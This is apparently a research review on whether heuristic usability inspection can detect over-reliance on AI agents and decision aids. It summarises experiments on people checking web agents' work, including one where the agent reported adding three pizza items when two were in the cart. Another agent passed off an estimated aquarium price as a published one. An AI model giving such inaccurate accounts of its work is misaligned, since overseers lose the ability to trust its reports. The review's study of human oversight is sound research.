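| Bank's telephone line | 34 students | 48 | 26% |
| Telephone line for bus routes | The same 34 students | 34 | 20% |
| Telephone bank transfer | 31 novices | 16 | 22% |
| Telephone bank transfer | 19 specialists | 16 | 41% |
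| Telephone bank transfer | 14 double specialists | 16 | 60% |

All three groups in the 1992 study read the same dialogue, so the rise from 22% to 60% must come from what the evaluators already knew. The double specialists gained most on problems specific to telephones. For example, 71% of them noticed that a spoken menu should describe each option before giving its number, against 11% of the ordinary specialists. The magazine readers had not attended the researchers' lecture on the heuristics, and they still found 38% of the problems in the directory. The percentages therefore measure the combined effect of the heuristics and the evaluators' knowledge, so we can't tell from them how much the heuristics contribute.

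No users took part in these studies. Nielsen and Molich drew up the lists of problems themselves, then added the ones they had overlooked but the evaluators had reported. Nielsen did the same in 1992, when six of the sixteen problems came from other people's reports.

Nielsen and Molich defend their lists of problems partly on the grounds that most of the problems were obvious from established knowledge in the field. They also argue that at least 34 people had worked through each system, so a major problem would very probably have bothered someone enough to complain. This second argument is convincing for a confusing menu, but not for over-reliance, which bothers nobody at the time. If one of these systems had encouraged over-reliance, the percentage of problems found would have been the same.

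Nielsen's 1994 analysis of 249 problems gives a more favourable figure. Ten well-chosen principles from the older sets explained 85% of the problems, and a partly different ten explained 95% of the 82 serious ones. But the problems had already been recorded, and Nielsen was the only rater. He also noted that it would be difficult to compare lists fairly, because usability specialists given one list would also apply principles they knew from the others.

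### What more evaluators can add

Because single evaluators miss so much, the case for the method depends on pooling. The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the chance that one evaluator finds a given problem. The chance of missing it is 1 − p, and if i evaluators work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^i. At least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^i. For an interface with N problems that are all equally easy to find, the expected number found is

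Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − p)^i).

In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted this curve to data from five user tests and six heuristic evaluations. They write λ instead of p and define it as the chance of finding the average problem. The fit was mostly very good, and the mean λ was 0.31. The table shows the share of problems found at that λ and at two lower values.

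| p | 1 evaluator | 5 evaluators | 15 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31% | 84% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each evaluator independently has a 31% chance of finding a given problem, five evaluators would find about 84% of the problems on average. If that chance is only 5%, a team would need about 36 evaluators to find the same share.

The mean of 0.31 hides wide variation. Nielsen and Landauer obtained 0.12 for a user test of an office suite and 0.58 for the double specialists on the telephone bank. Problems within one interface also differ, so a few may never be found even when the average is 0.31. Five evaluators could report 17 of a screen's 20 ordinary problems and miss the one that causes a financial loss. The popular rule that five test users reveal 85% of problems has a similar limit. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability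 Problems?* explains that the rule holds only for problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks they perform in the test.

Nobody seems to have measured how likely a single evaluator is to report over-reliance. If none of the ten heuristics leads evaluators to it, only those who think of it unaided will report it. Suppose one in twenty does. If five evaluators were chosen at random from the whole profession, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them reported it. But a company usually picks five colleagues who have attended the same courses and read the same books. In the extreme case, where either all five know about automation bias or none do, the chance stays at 5% however many of them inspect the screen. If no evaluator would think of it unaided, adding evaluators doesn't help. Adding a principle about over-reliance to the list could make each evaluator more likely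 to report it.

The model has another use that could mislead a team here. Nielsen and Landauer show how to estimate the number of problems still undiscovered, starting with as few as two evaluators:

p = 2 − Found(2)/Found(1), and N = Found(1)/p.

If one evaluator finds 8 problems on average and two together find 13, then p is 2 − 13/8, or 0.375, and N is about 21. The team would conclude that roughly eight problems remain. This estimate is rough, and the paper recommends using more data. But no amount of data would correct for a problem with p = 0, because it never enters either count and so isn't included in the estimated eight.

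### Doubts about the early comparisons

Inspectors' lists of problems can't show whether users would have had the same trouble, so other researchers compared inspection with user testing, in which people attempt tasks while someone watches. *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) describes how four groups at Hewlett-Packard evaluated a product before its release, each with a different technique. Heuristic evaluation found the most serious problems with the least effort, along with many unimportant ones.

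In *Damaged Merchandise?*, Gray and Salzman (1998) reviewed this study and four other influential comparisons and found faults in all of them. At Hewlett-Packard, four specialists had two weeks to inspect the product at their own pace, while the six participants in the user test had two hours each. In groups that small, one unusually gifted evaluator could account for the result. The severity raters could easily tell which problems came from the user test. Gray and Salzman also classify the inspection as an expert review, because the specialists did not work from a short list of principles, so the study may not have tested heuristic evaluation, although many people cite it in the method's favour.

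One of the better-designed comparisons favoured user testing. Karat, Campbell and Fiegel (1992) had people evaluate two office systems, either in user tests or in walkthroughs that combined set tasks with a list of guidelines. Gray and Salzman count 21 significant problem areas found only in user testing and three found only in the walkthroughs. They praise the study's design but criticise its statistics, which did not allow for differences between participants.

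Their objection to Nielsen's 1992 study is more basic. He counted a problem as real if any evaluator named it, and no group inspected the dialogue without the method. The study could show that experts name more problems than novices do, but not that those problems affect users or that the heuristics helped to find them. Their criticism of the design seems right to me, but the reviewers are mistaken in writing that Nielsen reported no statistical tests on the three groups. His paper gives t-tests with p below 0.001 for the differences between them.

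Gray and Salzman cite Michael Scriven's point that one can evaluate an axe by studying its steel, weight and handle, or by watching how well it cuts in the hands of a good axeman. Heuristic evaluation takes the first approach, examining the interface's design. The second approach, applied to an oversight interface, would measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions that overseers reject or report. None of the five comparisons measured anything like it. Gray and Salzman also warn that a method that works on office software may not find the problems of safety-critical systems.

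### Misses and false alarms

Later studies took more care over what counts as a real problem. Cockton and Woolrych (2002), in *Sale Must End*, compare the evaluators' predictions with problems observed in user tests. A hit is a predicted problem that users really have, a miss is a real problem that nobody predicted, and a false alarm is a prediction that the tests do not bear out. Two measures follow:

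thoroughness = hits / (hits + misses)

validity = hits / (hits + false alarms).

If users have 20 problems and the evaluators predict 30, of which 12 are real, thoroughness is 60% (12 of 20) and validity is 40% (12 of 30). The paper defines effectiveness as the product of the two, here 24%.

In *Understanding inspection methods*, Cockton and Woolrych (2001) had 99 analysts, working in groups, inspect the drawing editor of an office application. They then designed user tests to provoke every problem the analysts had predicted, and found that 65% of the predictions were false. Nielsen and Molich, by contrast, had reported few false positives, but they relied on their own judgement of what a problem was and made no formal count.

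Cockton and Woolrych report that 69% of the predictions cited a heuristic that did not properly apply. When analysts correctly applied a heuristic to a real problem, the problem tended to be minor or rare. Cockton and Woolrych suspect that analysts found the serious problems by common sense and picked a heuristic afterwards to justify them. In the refund screen example, over-reliance may likewise have been found by common sense and then filed under error prevention.

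False alarms also weaken the case for large teams, because any one analyst can add either a real problem or a false one to the pooled list. As Cockton and Woolrych added analysts, thoroughness rose and then levelled off, validity fell, and effectiveness peaked at seven analysts. The Nielsen and Landauer formula has no term for false alarms.

Validity was higher when Cockton, Woolrych and Hindmarch, in *Reconditioned Merchandise*, asked groups of final-year students to inspect a local transport website using a longer report form. The students had to explain how they found each problem, how the heuristic applied and why they had rejected any candidate problems. Validity was 50% in a pilot and somewhere between 48% and 63% in a replication, compared with 31% in the earlier study, whose abstract implies a slightly higher figure. The earlier study used a different product, so the form may not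 explain all of the improvement. Cockton and colleagues also report that analysts in the earlier study rarely found problems that took more than a trivial inspection to uncover. Over-reliance seems to be such a problem, since it develops over many batches and no single element of the screen shows it.

Thoroughness and validity quantify the objection to reporting over-reliance on every approval screen. If a company has ten such screens and overseers neglect their checks on three, an evaluator who flags all ten scores 100% for thoroughness and 30% for validity.

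### Disagreement between evaluators

Two competent evaluators often produce different reports on the same interface. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* cites research by Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen in which agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across several evaluation methods. For example, if two evaluators each find ten problems and have four in common, they have found 16 different problems between them, so their agreement is 4/16, or 25%.

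Picking the best evaluator is difficult because an evaluator's performance can vary between systems. When 34 students inspected both telephone systems for Nielsen and Molich, their ranking changed from one system to the other, and performance on one accounted for only a third of the variation in performance on the other.

User tests have the same weakness. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems they found, only 20% were detected by all four evaluators, and 46% by just one. The choice of users also affects the results. After a test with 12 users, Cockton and Woolrych concluded that random groups of six would have given widely differing views of which problems existed and how severe they were. Some "false alarms" in comparison studies may therefore be real problems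 that the test or its observers missed.

A language model can also act as an evaluator and repeat an inspection many times with little effort. But runs of one model share the same training and usually the same instructions, so they are not independent, and the formula would overestimate how much each run adds. A model trained on automation bias research might well mention over-reliance without prompting, but it might also do so for every approval screen, with the low validity described above. Even if the model had a high detection rate for ordinary usability problems, a team would have to compare its warnings about over-reliance with overseers' behaviour to judge whether they are valid.

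### Why the comparisons say little about automation bias

Even if heuristic evaluation had predicted every problem in these studies correctly, we still wouldn't know whether it can detect automation bias, because of the tasks in the user tests. *Falsification Testing for Usability Inspection Method Assessment* (Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch, 2004) describes the tasks from the drawing-editor study. Participants used PowerPoint 4.0 to copy a sketch, with a barrier at 60 degrees to the horizontal, and then moved or removed display stands. The predicted problems included toolbar buttons that were small and hard to tell apart, and error messages that stayed on screen for only five seconds. People who run into such problems hesitate, click the wrong thing or complain, which an observer can record.

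Participants in these tasks were never given a proposed drawing to accept, so over-reliance could not occur and could be neither a hit nor a miss. Critics also cannot treat the 65% rate of false predictions as evidence that evaluators would overlook automation bias on an approval screen.

The scoring could count against an evaluator who was right. Woolrych and colleagues derive test tasks from each prediction and code the prediction as a false alarm if the predicted difficulty does not appear. For example, an evaluator of the refund screen might predict that employees will approve batches unread. The researchers then test this with five employees and realistic batches that contain only correct refunds. The employees approve everything in seconds and say that the screen is easy to use. An observer who looks for difficulties sees none and records a false alarm. If one batch had contained the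 refund for the unreturned laptop, the same behaviour would have confirmed the prediction. The method could include such a test because researchers can design a task for any prediction, but they would have to include a wrong refund on purpose.

Cockton and Woolrych give misleading status bar messages as an example of a false alarm, because the messages do no harm "when users never read them". That is reasonable for a drawing editor, where users can see whether the drawing is right. On an approval screen, the message or the list may be the overseer's only evidence, so leaving it unread is itself a failure of oversight.

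Nielsen and Landauer note that a user test reveals a problem only if the user experiences it and the experimenter realises this. A user who over-relies on an agent and approves a wrong action believes they have completed the task quickly and successfully, and the experimenter will believe so too unless they know the action was wrong.

Missing elements are a related difficulty. In Nielsen's 1992 data, single evaluators found 33% of these problems on paper prototypes, compared with 45% of all problems. In running systems, they found them slightly more often than other problems. Nielsen thought this was probably because people get stuck in a running system when they need an element that isn't there, whereas on paper they turn the page. But evaluators can go straight through a screen that lacks any reason to stop and compare, as overseers do, so a working prototype would probably not help them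 notice what is missing.

Fuller, Arnold and colleagues (2022), who regularly inspect clinical software for the US Veterans Health Administration, report something similar in *Considerations and Strategies for Operationalizing Heuristic Evaluation Work*. In their experience, the method can lead reviewers to judge what is on the screen and ignore what might be missing. For example, a template for recording medication education could satisfy every heuristic and still not cover less common situations. Reviewers also tend to assume that the design is the right one and consider only how usable it is. This is professional experience, not an experiment, but it comes from people who use the method often and recommend it. They advise asking what the design should contain before judging what it does contain, and combining inspection with other methods.

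### An inspection of a decision aid for nurses

Cho, Keenan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System*, had six experts inspect software that suggests improvements to nurses' plans for palliative care. Nurses can accept or reject the suggestions, so over-reliance is at least possible. Overseers of AI agents face a similar choice, though this software isn't an agent.

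The six experts had doctorates in informatics and training in human-computer interaction, and four had nursing backgrounds. Each explored the software independently, worked through two patient cases and completed a yes-or-no checklist based on Nielsen's ten heuristics. They then rated the problems under each heuristic on the usual severity scale.

"User control and freedom" and "error prevention" had the worst average ratings, both 2.00. Under the first, the experts objected that nurses could not change a patient's outcome scores after entering them and that "Undo" worked only in some places. Under the second, they asked for a warning when a nurse clicks the minus button. They also commented on an uninformative error message, small type, unlabelled icons and the lack of a help function. "Flexibility and efficiency of use" had the mildest rating, 0.66.

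Nurses choose treatments in a menu headed "Action Required", based on the software's suggestions. If they accept unsuitable suggestions, they will probably do it here. The experts found that the menu had three different ways to close it, which was confusing, and that a nurse who had completed it could not bring it back with "Undo". These findings are useful, but they concern nurses who want to leave the menu or change a decision, rather than nurses who accept an unsuitable suggestion.

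Over-reliance does not appear among the reported problems or in the account of the main findings. An expert may still have raised it, because Cho and colleagues published only sample comments. A shortage of evaluators probably doesn't explain the absence, since six is more than the usual recommendation. The checklist may be a better explanation, since it directed the experts' attention to the ten heuristics. Cho and colleagues also don't mention putting a deliberately wrong suggestion in the patient cases, which might have prompted an expert to wonder whether a nurse would notice.

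The inspection did catch one problem that could affect a nurse's judgement. The software's pain scale used 1 for severe pain, the reverse of the scales nurses normally use. Correcting the scale makes the software's suggestions easier to check but gives nurses no new reason to check them. Only the experts with a nursing background noticed the problem, which agrees with Nielsen's results on double specialists.

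Cho and colleagues cite Nielsen's 1992 paper for the claim that three experts can identify 80% to 90% of usability problems. In that paper, groups of two or three double specialists read a short telephone dialogue and found 81% to 90% of its 16 known problems. A hospital that accepted the claim as stated might believe that an inspection had found nearly all of a decision aid's problems, including any tendency to encourage over-reliance.

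### The missing direct study

The most informative study would apply heuristic evaluation and user testing to the same interface. Evaluators would inspect an agent's approval screen with Nielsen's ten heuristics, and researchers would separately measure how often overseers using that screen accept wrong actions. Literature searches have found no such study, although one may exist.

Researchers would need to use several screens with different catch rates to see whether the evaluators' reports distinguish the bad screens from the good ones. Until someone does this, p for over-reliance and the rate of false alarms are both unknown.

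## Experiments on people checking a web agent's work

Several research groups have given people an agent's work, some of it wrong, and counted how much of the wrong work they accepted. Some groups also redesigned the screen and counted again. No evaluator did a heuristic evaluation of these screens, but the researchers describe the screens and the users' complaints in enough detail to make a reasonable guess at what one would have found.

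*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies, each with 12 participants. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files.

### Pizza, tuna and the aquarium

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a product in which the user types a request and the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit before accepting it. The user can then watch the agent work in a browser on the right of the screen, with its actions listed in text on the left, and can take over the browser at any time. Scrolling a page never needs approval, some actions always do, and a language model determines which of the rest need it. At the end, the user gets an answer and a trace of the agent's actions, in text and screenshots, to review.

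In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts, and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts ended with the wrong result.

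In the aquarium task, the agent's most common mistake was to estimate the youth price when it could not find it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two.

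The ten out of 12 includes mistakes that participants caught but could not get the agent to fix, so it does not measure over-reliance alone. The three who noticed the estimated price still did not arrive at the right answer. Two others realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State. They asked it for residents' prices, but it failed to apply them.

The participants also completed the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't report the result, but Mozannar and colleagues report a score of 74.58 for 12 users, evidently from the same session, since the three tasks and several of the quotations are the same. Usability researchers usually treat 68 as average, so the score is somewhat above that. Three quarters of the participants found the system easy to use and 92% did not find it unnecessarily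 complex, but only 42% wanted to use it frequently.

A product team that looked only at this score would have had little reason to worry about mistakes like the one over the aquarium price. The study had no second interface for comparison, so it can't show that ease of use caused the mistakes. But one participant, apparently the same one who trusted the unofficial aquarium price, felt comfortable leaving several tasks to run because "a lot of safeguards have been implemented".

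An inspection would probably have found most of the problems participants complained about. They called the text, plans and screenshots wordy and repetitive, and some struggled to resume a task after attending to another. Several wanted approval prompts to offer a third choice besides accepting and rejecting. Evaluators could report these problems under the heuristics of minimalist design, visibility of system status, and user control and freedom. They might also have objected that the agent presented an estimate as a published price. That would have been the most valuable finding, but an evaluator would have had to run a similar task and notice the estimate to make it.

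### Three shorter versions of the trace

Because participants found the trace too long, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of it. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short written justification with citations, in which clicking an underlined phrase brought up the relevant screenshot. The third was a specification that listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark next to each one the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

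Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. Each summary came with three tasks, two of which had wrong answers. Participants could also open the full trace. Afterwards they ranked the three summaries and the original Magentic-UI trace by overall preference, and eight of the twelve ranked all four by how well each would help them check answers. In the table, a lower rank is better.

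| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task | Preference rank | Checking rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Original trace | not measured | not measured | not measured | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Participants who approved a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". The flowchart showed the process most prominently, and participants who used it were the least accurate on wrong answers. This may be because a box such as "read the reviews" looks the same whether or not the agent read them properly. Evidence could also mislead participants. One accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for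 all the criteria that I can think of".

The percentages on wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst designs differ by six judgements. Each design also had its own tasks, and some may have been easier. The scoring differed too, because participants could answer "insufficient information", and the researchers accepted this as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. The results are a good reason to test the specification further, but they don't establish that it works better.

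The rankings are mixed evidence on whether users' preferences are a guide to good oversight. The three summaries fall in the same order for preference as for accuracy, which favours listening to users, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The original trace came last for preference and first for checking, so a designer who asked only which version people preferred would have dropped it. The two averages cover different numbers of people, but the contrast remains among the eight who gave both rankings. They placed the trace third of four for preference, with an average rank of 2.75, and first for checking. Two of them liked it least and still thought it the best for checking.

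The specification would also have done poorly in parts of an inspection. It was the slowest design, and one participant called it "not intuitive at all". Participants went back to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. An evaluator applying the heuristic "flexibility and efficiency of use" would report these returns as wasted effort, but they may be how participants caught more of the wrong answers.

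### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the original trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers on a screen like the original and four on the new one, with two wrong answers in each set. The researchers alternated the order and the pairing of tasks with screens, which removes the main weakness of the comparison between summaries.

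They report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of the scores. The calculation divides the gap by the standard deviation of the two groups combined, s, and then shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it:

g = J × (new average − old average) / s, with J ≈ 1 − 3/(4 × df − 1).

For two separate groups, df is the total number of scores minus two. The researchers call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

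When participants approved a wrong answer, their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 3.64 with the old screen and 4.82 with the new one. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the pooled standard deviation s, about 1.34, gives 0.88. With 11 ratings for each screen, df is 20 and the small-sample correction J is 0.96. Multiplying 0.88 by J gives a g of 0.85. The calculation for all answers together is slightly different because each participant used both screens, but g has the same meaning.

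| Measure | Old screen | New screen | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner, accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that there was none. The intervals are wide, and the first two include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect on speed or accuracy. The third only just excludes zero and should probably be wider, because the calculation treats the 22 ratings as independent although only 12 people took part.

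The published averages also imply a catch rate of 54% both before and after the redesign. On each screen, participants saw 24 wrong answers, approved 11 and caught the other 13. Overall accuracy rose slightly only because participants rejected two right answers on the old screen and none on the new one.

The change in confidence may matter more than its size suggests. With the old screen, participants' confidence averaged 5.05 when they approved a right answer and 3.64 when they approved a wrong one, so a low rating was a useful warning. With the new screen, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. A company that sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer would have caught some of the mistakes made with the old screen, but with the new one the ratings would have been almost no help in choosing which approvals to recheck.

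The green check marks are one possible cause. The researchers added them by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. "All checked against policy" on the refund screen has the same weakness. Participants also tended to verify the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

In the refund example, it was unclear whether employees would look at the list at all. In this experiment, the researchers told everyone to look, so it mainly measures how likely people are to notice the mistake when they do. That likelihood did not rise, although 24 cases per screen are too few to rule out a moderate improvement. In everyday use, people would probably look less. One participant admitted to being able to "shut [their] brain off when using these systems".

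Evaluators inspecting the old screen would very likely have recommended something like this redesign, since it addresses the long text and poor navigation. On the new screen, they would probably have reported the crowded panels and steep learning curve, as participants did. A good evaluator might also have objected that a green check mark shows only the agent's own assessment of its work, and so could plausibly create false confidence. But evaluators could not have learned from the screen that confidence would rise most when people were wrong, because that requires comparing users' ratings with the right answers.

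All the participants in the three studies worked for one large technology firm and had experience with agents, and other users might check more or less carefully. The second and third studies also used questions with a single right answer, which are easy to score but unlike much of an overseer's work. In the first study, one participant noticed that the agent had returned only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". A strict scorer would call that a missed error, but it may have been a sensible decision not to spend more time on the task.

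### Other redesigned traces

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, report a similar experiment with 14 participants recruited through a university. They first examined 96 records of web agents at work. An average record had about 12 steps, of which only three were needed to verify the answer. Their interface, HANSEL, picks out the web pages the agent relied on and shows them as live pages, with the agent's filters and searches still in place and the evidence highlighted. The comparison screen had ordinary links to the sources, and both screens included the full trace.

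Participants rated HANSEL easier to use than the comparison screen, at 4.71 out of 5 against 2.93. The table compares the other results with those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. In the HANSEL experiment, participants had to supply the right answer, not just reject the wrong one. The times cover only tasks they answered correctly.

| Measure | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old → new | Zhang and colleagues, comparison → HANSEL |
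|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 233 s → 221 s | 168 s → 130 s |
| Success when the agent was wrong | 13 of 24 → 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 → 19 of 28 |
| Success when the agent was right | 22 of 24 → 24 of 24 | 25 of 28 → 27 of 28 |
| Average confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.17 → 4.60 | 4.82 → 6.05 |

In both experiments, people checked faster and felt more confident, but their success with wrong answers changed little or not at all. The HANSEL results are more encouraging because success rose slightly, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues still see a risk of over-trust. Some participants used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks, while others confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted its answer. The software that selects the pages also missed about one in seven that human annotators considered necessary.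 An overseer who reads only the selected pages could make an omission error if a missing page contradicts the answer.

An evaluator would have good reason to praise HANSEL under minimalist design, since three quarters of the steps in a typical record don't help someone check the answer. The time saved is also useful, and a faster screen could lead people to check more answers in practice, even if each check is no better. Neither experiment could show whether people would check more, because the researchers required participants to check every answer.

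One redesign did clearly improve accuracy. Eight people answered questions about long records of agents' work, using either a standard interface or the one presented in *AgentGUI* (2026). With the new interface they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. But they knew from each question what to look for, such as how long something took or which files the agent produced. An overseer usually has no such question to work from. A well-organised screen would help an employee find out sooner whether the warehouse had received the laptop, but only if the employee thought to check before approving the refund.

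### Taking part in the plan and watching the agent

Involving the overseer earlier might help avoid these problems. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the study varied whether users could take part in each stage. Users who took part could repair imperfect plans and fix errors in execution, which improved the agent's overall performance, but in some tasks they made the plan worse.

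Involving users in the agent's work did not help them trust it when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. He et al. suggest that a plausible plan can mislead people into trusting a mistaken agent, much as a "reasonable" process did in the Magentic-UI study. Taking part was also mentally demanding and made users less confident in their decisions, whereas the redesigned traces made people more confident. Nielsen's heuristic of user control and freedom would favour letting people edit the plan, and the better task performance supports that advice. However, an evaluator should not assume that people who can correct an agent will also know when to distrust it.

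*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment on live monitoring in which 22 people each did eight web tasks alone and supervised an agent called Operator on eight others. Every website contained a manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. When supervising, participants watched recordings of the agent and could pause them. Letting a recording continue signalled approval, and skipping the task signalled disagreement.

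Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. But they noticed fewer manipulative designs. When asked, they said they had not been aware of one 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. This is partly because the agent itself avoided many of the manipulative designs, and because supervisors often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the manipulation. Supervisors can therefore get good outcomes despite weak scrutiny. The reverse also happened, since people had noticed the problem in some of the ten failed aquarium attempts.

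Participants' attention also narrowed to whatever the agent was doing. One said of a product the agent had chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the text panel and the browser and often missing actions as they did so, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Evaluators could find the divided screen and the missing reasons by inspection, but they would be less likely to predict the narrowed attention because they examine the whole screen on purpose. Participants almost always looked carefully when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, although eight tasks in an hour left little time for habituation to develop.

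### One screen with different catch rates

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues concerned a coding agent, but it had 36 participants and more evidence about confidence. The researchers planted defects that the visible checks did not reveal, and participants fixed only 28 of 71. After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A team that shortens review time should therefore check whether it has removed wasted effort or the reading that finds defects, because either can reduce review time by the same amount.

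The order of the tasks also seems to have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because those 11 cases came from six people and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The screen was identical throughout, so an evaluator would have written the same report about it whatever the order of the tasks.

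## Experiments on decision aids: ease of use and acceptance of wrong advice

People followed wrong advice from machines long before AI agents existed, and researchers have mostly studied this with decision aids, which recommend an action or warn of a problem but leave the decision to a person. Several of these experiments had far more participants than the web-agent studies, so they are more likely to show whether a screen that people find easier to use also makes them accept more wrong advice.

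A direct test would put the same wrong advice on two versions of a screen, ask users how easy each version was to use, and count how often they accepted the advice. Few experiments do all of this. Many compare an aid with no aid, which can show that automation bias exists but not which designs make it worse. Product teams seldom test this themselves. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) write in *AI in the hands of imperfect users* that usability testing of AI tools usually consists of heuristic evaluation, and they call for deeper testing of how people rely on the tools.

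### Wrong advice beside correct instruments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

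*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although instruments on the same screen contradicted them.

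Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid would therefore have looked beneficial in a test that measured only total performance.

The two groups found the task equally difficult, which suggests that the aid did not cause errors by making the task feel easier. But within the aided group, students who found the task less difficult tended to follow more wrong instructions. This correlation doesn't show whether ease led to over-reliance or the reverse, since anyone who simply does what the aid recommends will probably find the task easy.

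Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The article also mentions a study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. This study comes closer to comparing designs, and the automatic equipment presumably saved effort, but without ratings of ease of use, it can only suggest that easier aids lead people to accept wrong advice.

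In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka's group tested several ways to reduce errors. For half of the participants, the aid added the word "Verify" to every instruction, which had no effect on errors. Adding a second crew member had no effect either. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Telling them that they must check every instruction, without explaining these errors, had no clear effect. Adding "Please check before approving" to a screen in response to an inspection is therefore unlikely to help much.

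### Alerts for doctors and estimates for pathologists

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 senior medical students nine patient cases each. Every case included one medicine the patient should not receive, and one of these errors was potentially lethal. The software gave no alerts in some cases and correct alerts in others. In the rest, it warned about a safe medicine but not about the dangerous one.

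| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

These figures also imply that the alerts reduce mistakes only if they are correct in more than about two thirds of cases, counting both types of mistake equally. If the alerts are correct in a share q of cases, the average number of mistakes per case is 0.13q + 1.42(1 − q), compared with 0.56 without alerts. This assumes that people would rely on the alerts to the same extent whatever their accuracy, which is doubtful.

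The alert was rather good by ordinary usability standards. It described the problem, linked directly to a drug reference and let the student override it. But students had to give a reason only if they overrode the alert, so obeying it and removing the medicine took less work, even before counting the time needed to read the reference. Lyell and colleagues did not compare alert designs, so their experiment can't show how much this difference contributed to the acceptance of wrong advice.

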